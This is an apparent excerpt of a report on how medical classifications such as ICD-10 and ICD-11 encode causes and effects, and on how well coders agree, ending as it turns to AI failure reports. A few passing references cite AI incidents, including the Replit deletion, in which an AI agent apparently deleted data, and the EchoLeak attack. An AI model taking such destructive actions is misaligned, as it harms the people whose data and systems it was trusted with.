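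A classification can also have a cause built into it without the coder noticing. Before the eighth revision of the ICD, coders had to treat an aortic aneurysm (a bulge in the body's main artery) as syphilitic if the record gave no cause. WHO's ICD-10 manual warns people studying long-term trends that such assumptions change between revisions. A fall in recorded syphilitic aneurysms when the eighth revision took effect could have come from the rule change alone.

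### The dagger and the asterisk

A rule of precedence puts each disease in only one of two places, which is a problem for anyone who needs to find it in the other. ICD-9 introduced the dagger and asterisk system as a partial solution, and ICD-10 kept it. When a diagnosis contains both an underlying general disease and a manifestation in a particular organ that is a clinical problem in its own right, the coder gives two codes, one with a dagger (†) for the underlying disease and one with an asterisk (*) for the manifestation.

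For tuberculosis of the knee, the dagger code is A18.0†, tuberculosis of bones and joints, and the asterisk code is M01.1-*, tuberculous arthritis. The dash stands for a further character that gives the site. 3M's *Daggers, asterisks and other footnotes for ICD-11*, a post from a vendor of coding software, gives the full code for the knee as M01.16*. The A code belongs to the chapter on infections and the M code to the chapter on muscles, bones and joints, so one patient can appear in the statistics for both chapters. The symbols show which code is for the cause.

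WHO added the second code because specialists found the first unsatisfactory on its own. For example, a clinic for joint diseases counting its arthritis patients would have found those with tuberculous arthritis filed under infections.

The dagger code is compulsory, and the asterisk code must never stand alone, partly because the main statistics use the dagger codes. If a coder entered only M01.16*, the tuberculosis count would omit the patient. The asterisk categories are also incomplete by design. ICD-10 uses G22*, "Parkinsonism in diseases classified elsewhere", when parkinsonism is a manifestation of another disease, and G20 and G21 for other forms. Parkinsonism due to syphilis takes G22* together with A52.1† for the syphilis. G22* alone would show that another disease was responsible but not which one.

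The system covers only part of medicine, since ICD-10 has just 83 asterisk categories. Coders also have to look up how each condition is marked, because the arrangement varies. Every case of tuberculous meningitis takes the same pair of codes, but for tuberculosis of the urinary and genital organs, the asterisk code depends on the organ. Under "Other gonococcal infections", only some of the listed conditions have an asterisk code.

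### "Code first" and the rule on symptoms

The United States uses its own clinical version of ICD-10, ICD-10-CM, which doesn't use the two symbols. According to 3M, it combines some causes and manifestations into single codes. For example, one code can cover both type 2 diabetes and the kidney disease it has caused. But many causes and manifestations still have separate codes, and ICD-10-CM uses written instructions for these.

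The instruction "code first" appears under the manifestation's code and requires the coder to list the underlying disease first. "Use additional code" appears under the underlying disease's code and requires the coder to add the manifestation. For a patient with dementia in Alzheimer's disease, the coder enters Alzheimer's disease first and dementia second. Coders should therefore record the same two codes in the same order, whichever condition they look up first.

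ICD-11 has two similar instructions. "Code also" is compulsory, so a coder who records a diabetic cataract must add the type of diabetes. "Use additional code, if desired" is optional. If the cause is unknown and the condition needs treatment in its own right, the coder may report the condition alone despite a "code also" instruction. ICD-10 never allowed this for its asterisk codes.

Symptoms need a different rule because a symptom often adds little once the disease is known. American guidelines accept a symptom code when doctors have not confirmed a diagnosis that explains the symptom. After a diagnosis, the coder leaves out symptoms that routinely go with the disease and records any others. For example, when a patient has chest pain, the coder records the pain if doctors find no explanation, but omits it and records a heart attack if they find one.

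WHO has a similar rule for hospital records. If the recorded "main condition" is only the presenting symptom of a disease that doctors diagnosed and treated, the disease replaces it as the main condition. Under either rule, a patient's code can change from an effect to a cause as the investigation proceeds. The number of chest-pain codes at a hospital therefore depends partly on how often its doctors find the cause of the pain.

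### Injuries and their external causes

An injury has no underlying disease in the usual sense, so ICD-10 instead describes the nature of the injury, such as a broken hip, in Chapter XIX and its external cause, such as a fall or a traffic accident, in Chapter XX. The two vary independently, since a fall may only bruise a hip and a traffic accident may also break one. The coder can use a code from each chapter and doesn't have to choose between "fall" and "broken hip".

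External causes were a supplement to the main classification in ICD-9, but ICD-10 made them a full chapter, as CDC notes. Coders can also use external cause codes for diseases, for example to identify a toxic substance that made somebody ill. For an injury or poisoning, WHO's manual allows either the nature of the injury or its external cause to be the additional code, depending on the purpose of the data.

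ICD-10 treats intent as part of the external cause. For each drug, its index has separate codes for accidental poisoning, deliberate self-harm, undetermined intent and an adverse effect of the right drug properly given. The physical damage could be identical in all four cases, so a hospital that recorded only the damage couldn't tell a suicide attempt from a side effect.

### Choosing one cause of death

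Several diseases may contribute to a death, but most mortality statistics count only one cause per person. An international conference on the sixth revision of the International Classification of Diseases agreed to use the underlying cause. WHO defines this as the disease or injury that began the chain of events leading directly to death, or the circumstances of the accident or violence that produced the fatal injury. This choice is meant to help prevent deaths. Breaking the chain at any point may save a life, but WHO considers it most effective to prevent the first cause.

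Doctors record the chain on a standard certificate. Part 1 has several lines with the words "due to" printed between them. The condition that led directly to death goes on the top line, and each lower line gives the cause of the one above. Part 2 is for conditions that contributed to the death but were not in the chain. One of WHO's examples reads as follows:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1(a) | Pneumonia |
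| 1(b), which caused 1(a) | Hip fracture |
| 1(c), which caused 1(b) | Tripped on carpet |

The coder begins by giving every entry a code, and then looks for the starting point of the chain by working through up to eight steps:

1. If the certificate has only one condition, that condition is the starting point. This one has three.
2. If the doctor used only one line of Part 1, the first condition on it is the provisional starting point. This doctor used three lines.
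3. If the first condition on the lowest line could have caused everything above it, it is the provisional starting point. Tripping can break a hip, and a broken hip can lead to pneumonia, so the trip qualifies.

The coder can then skip to the sixth step and check whether something else on the certificate obviously caused the trip, but nothing did. The last two steps, which cover ill-defined conditions and conditions unlikely to cause death, don't change the result. A further set of instructions can replace the starting point with another condition, but none does so here. The death therefore counts as an accidental fall, although the patient died of pneumonia.

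Step six matters when a doctor has filled in the certificate badly. In another of WHO's examples, Part 1 gives sepsis due to peritonitis (an infection of the lining of the abdomen), and Part 2 mentions appendicitis with rupture. Peritonitis is at the bottom of the written chain, but a ruptured appendix is an obvious cause of it, so the coder moves the starting point to the appendicitis. WHO allows this only if there is no doubt about the connection.

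A certificate may also contain two chains. Suppose the doctor writes pneumonia on the first line, "hip fracture and heart failure" on the second, and "tripped on carpet, coronary atherosclerosis" on the third. Coronary atherosclerosis is a narrowing of the heart's arteries. Either chain could explain the pneumonia. Under the fourth step, the coder follows the chain mentioned first, so the starting point is the trip. If the doctor had put the heart conditions first on both lines, the starting point would have been coronary atherosclerosis, and the same death would have been classified under heart disease instead of accidents.

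This tie-break is arbitrary, but coders need one, and international comparisons require everyone to use the same one. It can make coders consistent with each other without showing which chain mattered more.

The starting point can be an event from years before the death. One certificate in WHO's manual lists pneumocystosis (a lung infection) for six months, HIV for five years, a ruptured spleen for seven years and a fist fight seven years before death. The coder may assume that the patient got HIV from a blood transfusion for the ruptured spleen, although the certificate doesn't mention one, and the fight becomes the provisional starting point. WHO permits such assumptions to make sense of the chain of causes a doctor recorded, but the assumed step doesn't get a code.

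Special instructions can also move the selected cause to a later point in the chain. If a certificate gives a heart attack due to coronary atherosclerosis due to generalised atherosclerosis, the starting point is the generalised disease. One instruction replaces it with coronary atherosclerosis, and another replaces that with the heart attack. The "underlying cause" in the published statistics is then the last event in the chain. WHO accepts that some of its instructions may look medically wrong, because they are designed to produce useful public health statistics. It asks countries to report apparent errors rather than correct them on their own, since national corrections would make the figures harder to compare.

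Mortality coders select one underlying cause, but WHO's ICD-11 guide says they should also record all the other causes on the certificate, which lets researchers study avoidable complications, for example. WHO also forbids certificate software from prompting doctors with a list of diagnoses, because prompts limit what doctors report. The doctor describes the chain of causes in free text, and the coder applies the categories afterwards.

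### Clusters in ICD-11

ICD-11 replaced the dagger and asterisk with a more general method called postcoordination, in which a coder joins several codes into a cluster. *Postcoordination of codes in ICD-11* (Mabon, Steinum and Chute, 2022) describes two types of code, stem codes, which can stand alone, and extension codes, which only add detail to a stem code. A forward slash joins one stem code to another, and an ampersand attaches an extension code. According to 3M, tuberculous arthritis of the knee is coded as 1B12.40/FA10.0.

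Mabon and colleagues give a more elaborate example, a patient who broke a hip by tripping over a loose rug at home:

NC72.30&XK9K&XJ5V7&XJ44E/PA60&XE3WK&XE266

The codes before the slash describe the injury. NC72.30 is a fracture at the top of the thigh bone, and the three extension codes record that it was on the right, ran straight across the bone and did not break the skin. After the slash, PA60 is an unintentional fall on the same level or from a low height, XE3WK is the rug and XE266 is the home.

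ICD-10 could record many of these facts, but it had no systematic way to link the diagnoses that belonged to one adverse event, as Southern, Harrison and colleagues (2022) point out in *The three-part model for coding causes and mechanisms of healthcare-related adverse events*. If a patient had two injuries and two mishaps during one hospital stay, a reader of the codes might not know which mishap had led to which injury. ICD-11 can give each injury its own cluster of codes.

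The coding software offers three main kinds of link between stem codes. "Has causing condition" corresponds to the dagger, and the coder must fill it in if the cause is known. "Has manifestation" corresponds to the asterisk and is optional. "Associated with" covers conditions that belong together but are not necessarily cause and effect. All three appear as the same slash in the finished cluster, so someone who sees only the cluster must know what the codes mean, or which rules apply to them, to tell whether one condition caused the other.

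Greater freedom to combine codes also gives coders more ways to describe the same thing. ICD-11 has a ready-made code for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye from diabetes. The correct cluster is 9B71.0Z/5A11, where 5A11 adds type 2 diabetes. Mabon and colleagues found that a coder could instead combine the code for unspecified retinopathy with type 2 diabetes to get 9B71.Z/5A11. The software checks for duplicates of this sort and catches some, but in 2022 it did not catch this one. A researcher who counted only the correct code would miss patients coded the other way.

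### Harm, cause and mode

Southern and colleagues describe the three-part model that ICD-11 uses to code harm caused by medical care. The harm is the patient's injury or illness. The cause is the aspect of care involved, such as a drug or other substance, a procedure or a device. The mode is how the cause produced the harm. Harm codes can come from any of the first 22 chapters, while cause and mode codes come from Chapter 23, on external causes.

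Warfarin is a drug that prevents blood clots, and too much of it can cause severe bleeding. If an overdose leads to bleeding inside the skull, the cluster is 8B0Z/PL00&XM86W0/PL13.0:

| Code | Meaning | Part of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 8B0Z | Intracranial haemorrhage | Harm |
| PL00 | A drug or biological substance associated with harm in treatment | Cause |
| XM86W0 | Warfarin | Detail of the cause |
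| PL13.0 | Overdose | Mode |

Southern and colleagues begin their paper with a similar patient, who bled because an antibiotic interacted with the warfarin. The harm and the main drug are the same, but the mode would be PL13.9, the code for a drug interaction. If the patient had taken the right dose in the right way, the mode would be PL13.2. A hospital needs to know which happened, because checking doses would not prevent an interaction between two correctly dosed drugs. The mode is as useful for choosing a repair here as the mechanism was in the Replit case.

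"Cause" has an unusually narrow meaning in this model. In the warfarin cluster, it identifies the drug but not what went wrong. The mode comes closer to explaining that, to varying degrees. In another example from Southern and colleagues, a patient falls out of a hospital bed and breaks a hip because a nurse forgot to raise the bedrails. The cause code is "other healthcare-related causes" and the mode is "fall in healthcare". A fall is an observable event, not a mechanism, and the cluster doesn't include the forgotten bedrails, so anyone trying to work out what to fix would have to go back to the written record.

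An incident can also have several modes. Consider a patient with an infected central venous catheter, a tube that runs into a large vein. A nurse made an error and failed to keep the catheter sterile, and the unit's workload was excessive. The cluster is NE83.1&XN6BM/PL11.4/PL12.5/PL14.Y:

| Code | Meaning | Part of the model |
|---|---|---|
| NE83.1 | Infection arising from a device, implant or graft | Harm |
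| XN6BM | *Staphylococcus aureus*, the bacterium responsible | Detail of the harm |
| PL11.4 | Failure of sterile precautions | Mode |
| PL12.5 | Operator error | Mode |
| PL14.Y | Another specified aspect of care, here excessive workload | Mode |

This cluster preserves more than a single code could, since a coder does not have to decide whether the nurse or the workload was "the" cause. But ICD-11 has no specific code for excessive workload, so the cluster uses a residual category, and someone reading only the cluster could not tell what the problem was. There is no separate code for the catheter either, although the harm code implies a device. In the written account, the workload may have contributed to the nurse's error, which led to the failure of sterile precautions, but the cluster lists these three modes separated by slashes, without their causal order. A death certificate shows a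 causal chain better because its lines are joined by "due to".

Southern and colleagues report that the model did well in field tests, but those tests used only a few coders, who had special training and had helped to develop the codes. The tests don't show how consistently ordinary coders would use the model.

### When the record shows only a sequence in time

A coder who uses a cause code from Chapter 23 in a cluster is recording that medical care harmed somebody, and needs grounds for doing so. *Decision algorithm for when to use the ICD-11 3-part model* (Eastwood, Khair and Southern, 2022) sets out three questions that a team of coders developed during a field trial with 3,011 hospital records. Did the patient experience an event or develop a condition in the context of healthcare? Does the record document a causal link to a drug, a device, a procedure or another aspect of care? Did the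 patient suffer actual harm as a result? The coder uses the three-part model only if all three answers are yes.

The second question excludes many cases where an earlier event seems to have caused a later one. Eastwood and colleagues describe a patient who developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, on the third day after a knee replacement, but nobody wrote that the operation had caused it. The coder records atrial fibrillation and adds extension codes to show that it was acute, developed after admission and was postoperative, but does not code the operation as a cause. Similarly, for pneumonia two days after abdominal surgery, the cluster CA40.Z&XY7V records only the pneumonia and its timing.

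To decide whether the record documents a causal link, coders look mainly at the words that connect one condition to another:

| What the wording supports | Connecting words |
|---|---|
| A causal link | due to, caused by, arising from, attributed to, secondary to |
| An unclear relationship | associated with, incidental to |
| Only that the conditions occurred together or in sequence | after, following, with, in, on day 3 |

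When the wording matches the last row, the coder looks for more evidence in the record or asks the clinician. If neither settles it, the coder leaves the conditions unlinked. This will sometimes omit a real cause, because a doctor who writes "pneumonia after surgery" may well believe the surgery caused it. But linking every such case would add many coincidences to the statistics on medical harm, since hospital patients are often ill for other reasons.

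The rule has exceptions where the clinical context makes the cause plain. A haematoma (a collection of blood) at the site of a hip replacement would not have formed without the operation, so a coder can link the two even if the record says only "after". The same applies to a severe allergic reaction after a dose of amoxicillin, because such reactions are a well-known risk of the drug. Coders still need medical judgement, and two of them could disagree about how plain a cause has to be.

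ICD-11 uses "associated with" a little awkwardly. In a medical record, the phrase leaves causation unclear, and in category titles WHO uses it only for conditions with no implied causal sequence. Yet the coding software also uses "associated with" as the label under which coders add the cause and mode of a medical injury. There the link is causal because the codes come from Chapter 23. In clusters without a Chapter 23 code, it may be harder to tell what the coder meant.

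The third question, about actual harm, separates injuries from near misses. ICD-11 has different codes for near misses, in Chapter 24. Eastwood and colleagues give the example of a man who took both the generic and the brand-name version of a cholesterol drug for two weeks. He took double the recommended dose but suffered no injury, so the code is QA70, an overdose without injury or harm. A similar code would suit EchoLeak, which could then be classified without a hypothetical consequence.

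### Which code comes first

A cluster can hold codes for both a cause and its effects, but one code has to come first, and some statistics keep only that one. WHO bases the order on how the data will be used. The code that best describes the cause comes first for mortality and prevention, while the main condition comes first for hospital statistics. The main condition is the reason for admission, as established by the end of the stay.

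Mortality and hospital coding can list a cause and its manifestation in opposite orders. If a patient with type 2 diabetes dies in a diabetic coma, the mortality cluster is 5A11/5A23, with the diabetes first and the coma second. In a hospital coding example from Mabon and colleagues, the order is 5A23/5A11. Under ICD-10, hospital coders could similarly reverse the dagger and asterisk codes when the manifestation was the main focus of care.

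The three-part model lists the harm first, then the cause, then the mode. This order suits a hospital reviewing injuries to its patients, because the injury brings the case to its attention. Mortality statistics rely on the opposite order. If a person trips on a carpet, breaks a hip and dies of pneumonia, the mortality tables list the death under the fall. If the same person survives, the hospital's cluster begins with the fracture, so a table that kept only the first code would not show the fall.

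## How well do medical coders agree?

The ICD's rules about precedence, linked codes and order help only if different coders apply them the same way. Most studies of this agreement report Cohen's κ or Krippendorff's α.

### Linked codes in the Chinese pilot

China tried out ICD-11 in 59 leading hospitals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision*, describe a two-day online course for the hospitals' coders and the exam that followed. In one part of the exam, the coders coded 25 short case summaries and diagnostic statements, of which seven needed only one code and 18 needed a cluster of codes. The researchers then picked one coder at random from each of 58 hospitals and compared their answers with each other and with a standard set by experienced coders.

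| Cases | Correct stem code | Correct whole expression | α for the whole expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 92.2% | 82.9% | 0.792 |
| 7 that needed one code | 93.7% | 91.4% | 0.852 |
| 18 that needed a cluster | 91.6% | 79.1% | 0.761 |

The overall α is 0.792, just below the 0.80 that Krippendorff recommends. Because the cases had different diagnoses, coders would seldom match by chance, so this α corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 80%. When the researchers ignored the order of the codes, α rose only to 0.799, so order accounted for little of the disagreement.

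Coders chose the right stem code almost as often in the cluster cases as in the simple ones, but they got the whole expression right 12 percentage points less often. This suggests that most coders recognised the condition and that the mistakes were in what they had to add to it. Of these mistakes, 66.4% were omissions, 30.9% were wrong additions, and the rest were unnecessary additions.

When coders left out a code, it was often the one for the cause. The correct cluster for gastritis due to IgA vasculitis, an inflammation of small blood vessels, is DA42.Y/4A44.92. Nine of the 58 coders entered only DA42.Y, "other specified gastritis", which left the vasculitis out of the record. Six coders left out ulcerative colitis as the cause of a toxic megacolon, a dangerous swelling of the large bowel. ICD-11 requires the second code in both cases. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the software misled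 coders, who may have thought they had finished when a search returned a term that exactly matched the diagnosis.

When coding mild dementia caused by late-onset Alzheimer's disease, 31% of coders omitted 8A20, the code for Alzheimer's disease. This omission loses less information, since the title of the dementia code already mentions Alzheimer's. It still breaks the counting rule, because the dementia code, like an asterisk code in ICD-10, must not be the main entry in statistics.

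Among these examples, coders did worst on the case of a patient with hearing damage from a normal dose of the antibiotic gentamicin. The question included an instruction to use the three-part model of harm, cause and mode, but only 30 of the 58 coders gave the full answer. Of the 47 who coded the harm correctly, 17 left out or miscoded the cause or the mode.

Coders cannot always add the missing part. In *Documentation of Drug-Related Problems with ICD-11*, Andrikyan, Jung-Poppe and colleagues (2022) tried to code 50 adverse drug reactions from a German hospital with WHO's official software. For 35 of them, the software's rules on permitted combinations blocked the full three-part cluster in its standard order. For example, they could not link a gastrointestinal bleed to an overdose of warfarin. The Chinese software had no such restrictions, so this problem does not explain the omissions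 in the exam.

The Chinese figures are probably higher than they would be for everyday coding. The hospitals were among the best equipped in their regions, and the exam gave coders a short statement of the diagnosis, but in practice they have to find it in a patient's record. The pilot produced 3.7 million coded diagnoses from real patients, but Zhang and colleagues did not calculate α or accuracy from those.

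### Longer codes and longer records

An ICD code becomes more specific with each character, so agreement depends on how much of the code researchers compare. *Reliability, usability and applicability of the ICD-11 beta draft* (2019) reports a German test in which 23 physicians coded 210 cases of hand injuries and diseases. Agreement, measured by α, was 0.67 for the ICD-11 draft and 0.71 for ICD-10. According to Zhang and colleagues, the ICD-11 figure applies to four-character codes, and α drops to 0.251 when full codes are compared. If two coders both wrote NC72 for a broken hip but chose different digits after the point, they would agree only in the four-character comparison.

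The small difference between the two revisions is weak evidence against ICD-11, since the physicians were using an unfinished draft. The difference between 0.67 and 0.251 matters more, because a published α is hard to interpret without knowing the level of detail at which codes were compared. A database that stores long codes may be reliable only for their first few characters.

Coders who work from whole records also have to decide which condition is the main one. In *Field testing a new ICD coding system* (2022), Eastwood, Southern and colleagues gave six professional coders in Calgary 20 hours of classes and 40 hours of practice at home. Two coders then coded the same hospital charts with a draft of ICD-11. After 40 charts, κ for the main condition was only 0.50, even though the researchers compared just the broad parent codes, so that BA41 (a heart attack) would match BA41.0 (a particular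 type of heart attack). After more training and discussion, κ reached 0.88 by the sixtieth chart.

The Canadian coders had much more training than the Chinese ones but agreed less at first, most likely because they had to choose the main condition from a complete chart, though the draft rules were also still changing. The later figure of 0.88 may be slightly too high, because the team kept training until agreement was good and then stopped measuring it.

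Choosing a main diagnosis is even harder in intensive care, where several organs may fail at once. Misset, Nakache and colleagues had two senior physicians from other hospitals recode 100 records from a French research database in ICD-10 for *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients* (2008). Both physicians chose the treating doctor's main diagnosis in 34% of cases, only one did in 35%, and neither did in 31%. Across all diagnoses, the three coders shared only 18% of the codes, and κ was 0.26.

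The treating doctor knew the patient, which could explain some of the mismatch, but the two outside physicians also disagreed with each other after reading the same documents. They agreed well on whether to record a coma (κ 0.82) but much less on acute respiratory failure (κ 0.42), the most common diagnosis in the sample.

The coders also differed in how many codes they recorded. One set of outside codes averaged 5.46 per patient and the other 4.31. Even if every code in the shorter lists had appeared in the longer ones, about a fifth of the codes in the longer lists would have had no match. Some of the disagreement is therefore about when to stop coding, which would not show up on a form with room for only one code.

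### The injury and its external cause

ICD-10 has separate codes for the nature of an injury and its external cause, so injury codes allow a rough comparison between classifying by effect and classifying by cause. *Validity and reliability International Classification of Diseases-10 codes* (Paleczny, Osagie and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 27 studies of injury codes, nine of which reported Cohen's κ.

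| Type of code | Injury category | Mean κ |
|---|---|---|
| External cause | Transport and pedestrian injuries | 0.93 |
| External cause | Abuse | 0.82 |
| External cause | Poisoning | 0.74 |
| External cause | Self-harm | 0.48 |
| Nature of injury | Spinal cord injuries | 0.65 |
| Nature of injury | Lower-limb injuries | 0.54 |

The average κ is about 0.74 for the four external causes and about 0.59 for the two body regions. These averages don't show that causes are easier to code than injuries, because different people coded different patients in each category, often in only one or two studies. κ for lower-limb injuries alone ranged from 0.26 to 0.95, a much larger spread than the gap between the averages.

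The variation in agreement among external causes is more informative. A coder can usually tell from the record whether a vehicle was involved, but coding self-harm requires knowing what the patient intended, which the patient may not have told anyone or the doctor may not have written down. *Incident 1152*, the AI Incident Database's record of the Replit deletion, also has a field for intent, and there is no reason to expect it to be as reliable as a field for the observable event.

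A trauma registry in northern Russia allows a closer comparison because two people independently entered the same 1,696 injuries. *Injury registration for primary prevention in a provincial Russian region* reports a κ of 0.99 for the ICD-10 diagnosis, 0.93 for the injury mechanism (such as being hit by a falling tree) and between 0.77 and 0.87 for the factors that contributed at each stage. The diagnosis figure may mostly measure careful copying, since the paper does not list the diagnosis among the fields that staff coded from free text. Staff did code both the mechanism and the contributing factors from free text, and they agreed less on the factors.

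Poor documentation affects both kinds of code. *Reliability of Routinely Collected Hospital Data for Child Maltreatment Surveillance*, an Australian study, points out that records are often incomplete or inconsistent, so two coders with the same file may reasonably choose different codes. Giving coders more training would not supply the facts missing from the records.

### Event type, cause and severity in safety reports

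Patient-safety incident reports resemble reports of agent failures more than diagnoses do. Somebody describes what went wrong, and a coder decides what type of event it was, why it happened and how much harm it did. Researchers have sometimes measured how well the same coders agree on more than one of these questions.

*Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice* (Gaal, Verstappen and colleagues, 2011) looked for preventable incidents in Dutch patients' records and measured agreement on all three. *Getting the whole story* had two researchers code complaints from hospital patients. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* had pharmacists classify errors in prescriptions for children. *Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery* had four reviewers code 141 problems in surgical patients.

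| Study | Event or error type | Contributing cause | Severity or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaal and colleagues | κ 0.64 | κ 0.74 | κ 0.63 |
| *Getting the whole story* | Gwet's coefficient 0.69 for broad domains, 0.55 for specific categories | Not reported | Weighted κ 0.63 |
| *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* | κ at least 0.77 | Not reported | κ at least 0.76 |
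| *Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery* | "Fair" over 18 categories | Not reported | "Moderate" |

In the Dutch records and the prescriptions, agreement was no higher on severity than on event type. Reviewers in the spine study agreed more on severity than on type of error, but they had 18 types to choose from, and weighted κ gives partial credit when coders choose neighbouring levels of severity. These results give little support to the idea that effects are easy to code because anyone can see them.

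The high figure for causes in the Dutch study is surprising, and there are two reasons to be careful with it. First, Gaal and colleagues tested agreement on only 50 patient records. They found 211 incidents in 1,000 records, so a typical sample of 50 would contain about ten. Second, they compared only the first cause each reviewer listed, although the 211 incidents had 348 causes in total.

*A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* also uses only the first category for each report, because κ allows only one, and reports a κ of 0.73 on incident type. The calculation is sound, but it leaves out any disagreement over the second and third categories.

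In *Analysis of unintended events in hospitals*, Smits, Janssen and colleagues (2009) measured how well analysts agreed on root causes. They used the same scheme as the Dutch general-practice study, the Eindhoven Classification Model, which divides root causes into groups such as technical, organisational and human. Experienced analysts had already analysed the reports, and other analysts then analysed them again. In 150 reports, the descriptions of the root causes matched in 54% of comparisons, partly matched in 17% and did not match in 29%. κ for the number of causes was 0.46. In another 150 reports, κ for classifying the causes was 0.71 at the broadest level and 0.63 at the most detailed.

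Finding the causes therefore seems harder than classifying them. Two analysts may both call a missed check a "human" cause, but only one of them may also list the understaffed ward. A study that compares only the first cause, or that gives coders a list of causes to classify, doesn't measure this disagreement.

A larger, more recent test is consistent with the figures for naming causes. In *Causes and types of voluntarily reported unintentional medication discrepancies in care transitions*, two junior researchers independently assigned causes to 992 medication incidents. They agreed on 73.5% (κ = 0.62) and settled every disagreement by discussion. This doesn't show that another pair of researchers would have settled on the same causes.

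### Judging what caused the harm

Some disagreement arises because coders have to judge whether one thing caused another. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven investigators used an established questionnaire to assess whether a drug had caused the reaction in each of 40 cases, rating the link as unlikely, possible, probable or definite. κ was 0.45 overall and ranged from 0.27 to 0.86 between pairs of investigators.

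The same difficulty arose in an early trial of ICD-11's three-part model. Forster, Bernard and colleagues (2017), in *A World Health Organization field trial assessing a proposed ICD-11 framework*, gave 45 short case descriptions to WHO's own advisory group on quality and safety. More than half of the raters could assign a code for harm in 31 cases, but for cause and mode in only 20 of those. Raters had little trouble with cases that had a clear cause, such as a drug given wrongly, but much more with a pressure ulcer, which may come from poor nursing or from the patient's illness.

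ICD-11's list of connecting words is meant to reduce this kind of judgement, but Andrikyan and colleagues think the list is too imprecise. Doctors often write "cough after initiation of ACE inhibitor treatment" when they suspect the drug, and a coder who follows the list would record no link because of the word "after". Even if the list makes coders consistent, doctors may still describe the same suspicion in different words.

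Judging whether harm was preventable is harder still. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (2018), Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues had a Dutch hospital committee review 50 deaths a second time without seeing its earlier conclusions. When a different specialist examined the record the second time, κ was 0.66 on whether an adverse event had occurred but 0.03 on whether it was preventable. When the same specialist examined it both times, κ on preventability was 0.64. The sample is small, and the confidence interval for the 0.03 reaches 0.55. Klein and colleagues suspect that agreement was low because preventability lacked a clear definition. The contrast fits that explanation, since each specialist could have been applying their own definition fairly consistently.

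High raw agreement can hide low agreement beyond chance. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, general practitioners agreed in 92.9% of 3,447 cases on whether avoidable harm had occurred, but κ was only 0.12, as can happen when one answer is rare. On 335 cases, the practitioners agreed less often with the study team (69.0%), but κ was higher, at 0.37. The practitioners often saw harm where the team saw substandard care but no harm.

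Overlapping categories also cause disagreement. Two pharmacists in Andrikyan and colleagues' study initially agreed on 88% of 100 drug problems. One ambiguous case was a patient taking amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, with 40 mg of simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol. German prescribing information forbids more than 20 mg of simvastatin in that combination. The error is a contraindication, an overdose and a drug interaction, and ICD-11 has a separate mode code for each. Separating cause from consequence would not have helped the pharmacists choose between these categories, and it would not help with Microsoft's overlapping categories for supply chain compromise and MCP abuse.

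Residual categories can also overlap with specific ones. *Can nonclinicians classify medication discrepancies as accurately as clinical pharmacists* compared research assistants with a pharmacist on 945 discrepancies between medication lists. Agreement (α) was 0.81 overall but only 0.31 for "Other". In every disputed case, the pharmacist chose "Other" and the assistants chose "omission".

### Training and instructions

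Training helps when people disagree about how to apply a definition. The pharmacists who classified children's prescriptions practised on shared records and discussed their differences before the study began. At that point, their lowest κ was 0.77 for error type and 0.76 for severity, and a year later it was 0.95 and 1.0. The Canadian coders improved similarly.

Training has helped less where the record leaves coders with many choices. The outside physicians in the French intensive-care study had attended a three-hour course on national guidelines, with refreshers every two years, and the researchers had audited their first ten records. The guidelines proposed 662 codes, and Misset and colleagues wondered whether that was too many to use reliably.

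Another approach is to give coders less to decide. In *Patient safety in prisons*, McFadzean, Davies and colleagues (2023) told two clinicians to code only what a report explicitly stated. The two reached a κ of 0.82 on the primary type of incident. But this rule keeps any cause that nobody wrote down out of the data. The coders could identify no contributing factor in 670 of 3,652 reports, though presumably most of those incidents had one. The same rule would leave many more agent failures without a recorded cause, because the people writing those reports often don't know the mechanism.

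### Agreeing on the wrong code

Agreement doesn't imply accuracy, because it compares coders with each other rather than with a standard. The nine Chinese coders who entered only DA42.Y for the gastritis were all wrong, but each pair of them raised α because their answers matched.

A coding rule can also make many coders agree on the wrong code. According to *Assessment of the Accuracy of Firearm Injury Intent Coding*, American coders using ICD-10-CM must record a shooting as an accident if the chart does not describe the intent. Under the previous revision, they recorded it as undetermined. If a doctor treats an assault victim and writes nothing about how the shooting happened, two careful coders will now both record it as an accident. Under the old rule, both would have correctly recorded it as undetermined.

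Transport injuries had the highest mean κ in Paleczny and colleagues' review, at 0.93, but sensitivity, the share of real cases that the codes identified, ranged from 33% to 96%. An analyst who looked only at κ might trust a count that missed many of the injuries. Similarly, coders in the Canadian field test reached a κ of 0.88 on the main condition, but in the first hospital their codes identified only 31% of the cases of healthcare-related harm that nurses found in the charts. Eastwood and colleagues note that neither the coders nor the nurses had received definitions of each harm, which may explain part of the shortfall.

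The standard itself may be open to dispute. The Australian researchers who studied child maltreatment avoided the words "correct" and "incorrect" because either the auditor or the coder could be mistaken when they disagree. In *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors*, seven experts reached consensus on the severity of 42 of 47 medication errors. They matched the original classification in only 25 of the 47, and when they differed from it, they usually rated the error as more severe. Their consensus is some reason to prefer their ratings, but specialists can share a tendency to see danger in the errors they study.

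Severity ratings also depend on what the people filing reports count as harm. *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care* (Hope, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) examined 388 incidents that staff in England and Wales had filed as "no harm". In 107 of them (28%), the written account described harm to a patient or family. One patient died after a nurse gave ten times the prescribed dose of an antipsychotic drug. The researchers agreed well on severity (κ 0.79), but they counted psychological harm, which the reporting system's definitions did not explicitly include. Some of the 107 "no harm" ratings were therefore mistakes, while others followed a narrower definition of harm.

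Results can change a lot while agreement stays about the same. The seven investigators who assessed drug reactions judged the same 40 cases again with a new questionnaire, and their agreement was again only moderate. But they called the link to the drug "definite" in 125 of 280 judgements, compared with 8 using the old questionnaire.

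## How well do coders of AI failures agree?

Coders may agree more about the effects of AI failures than about their causes, because the harm is often visible while the fault behind it is hidden. Few researchers have tested this, and the most direct evidence comes from a study in which the same two people coded both causes and effects.

### Harms and failure modes in child-related incidents

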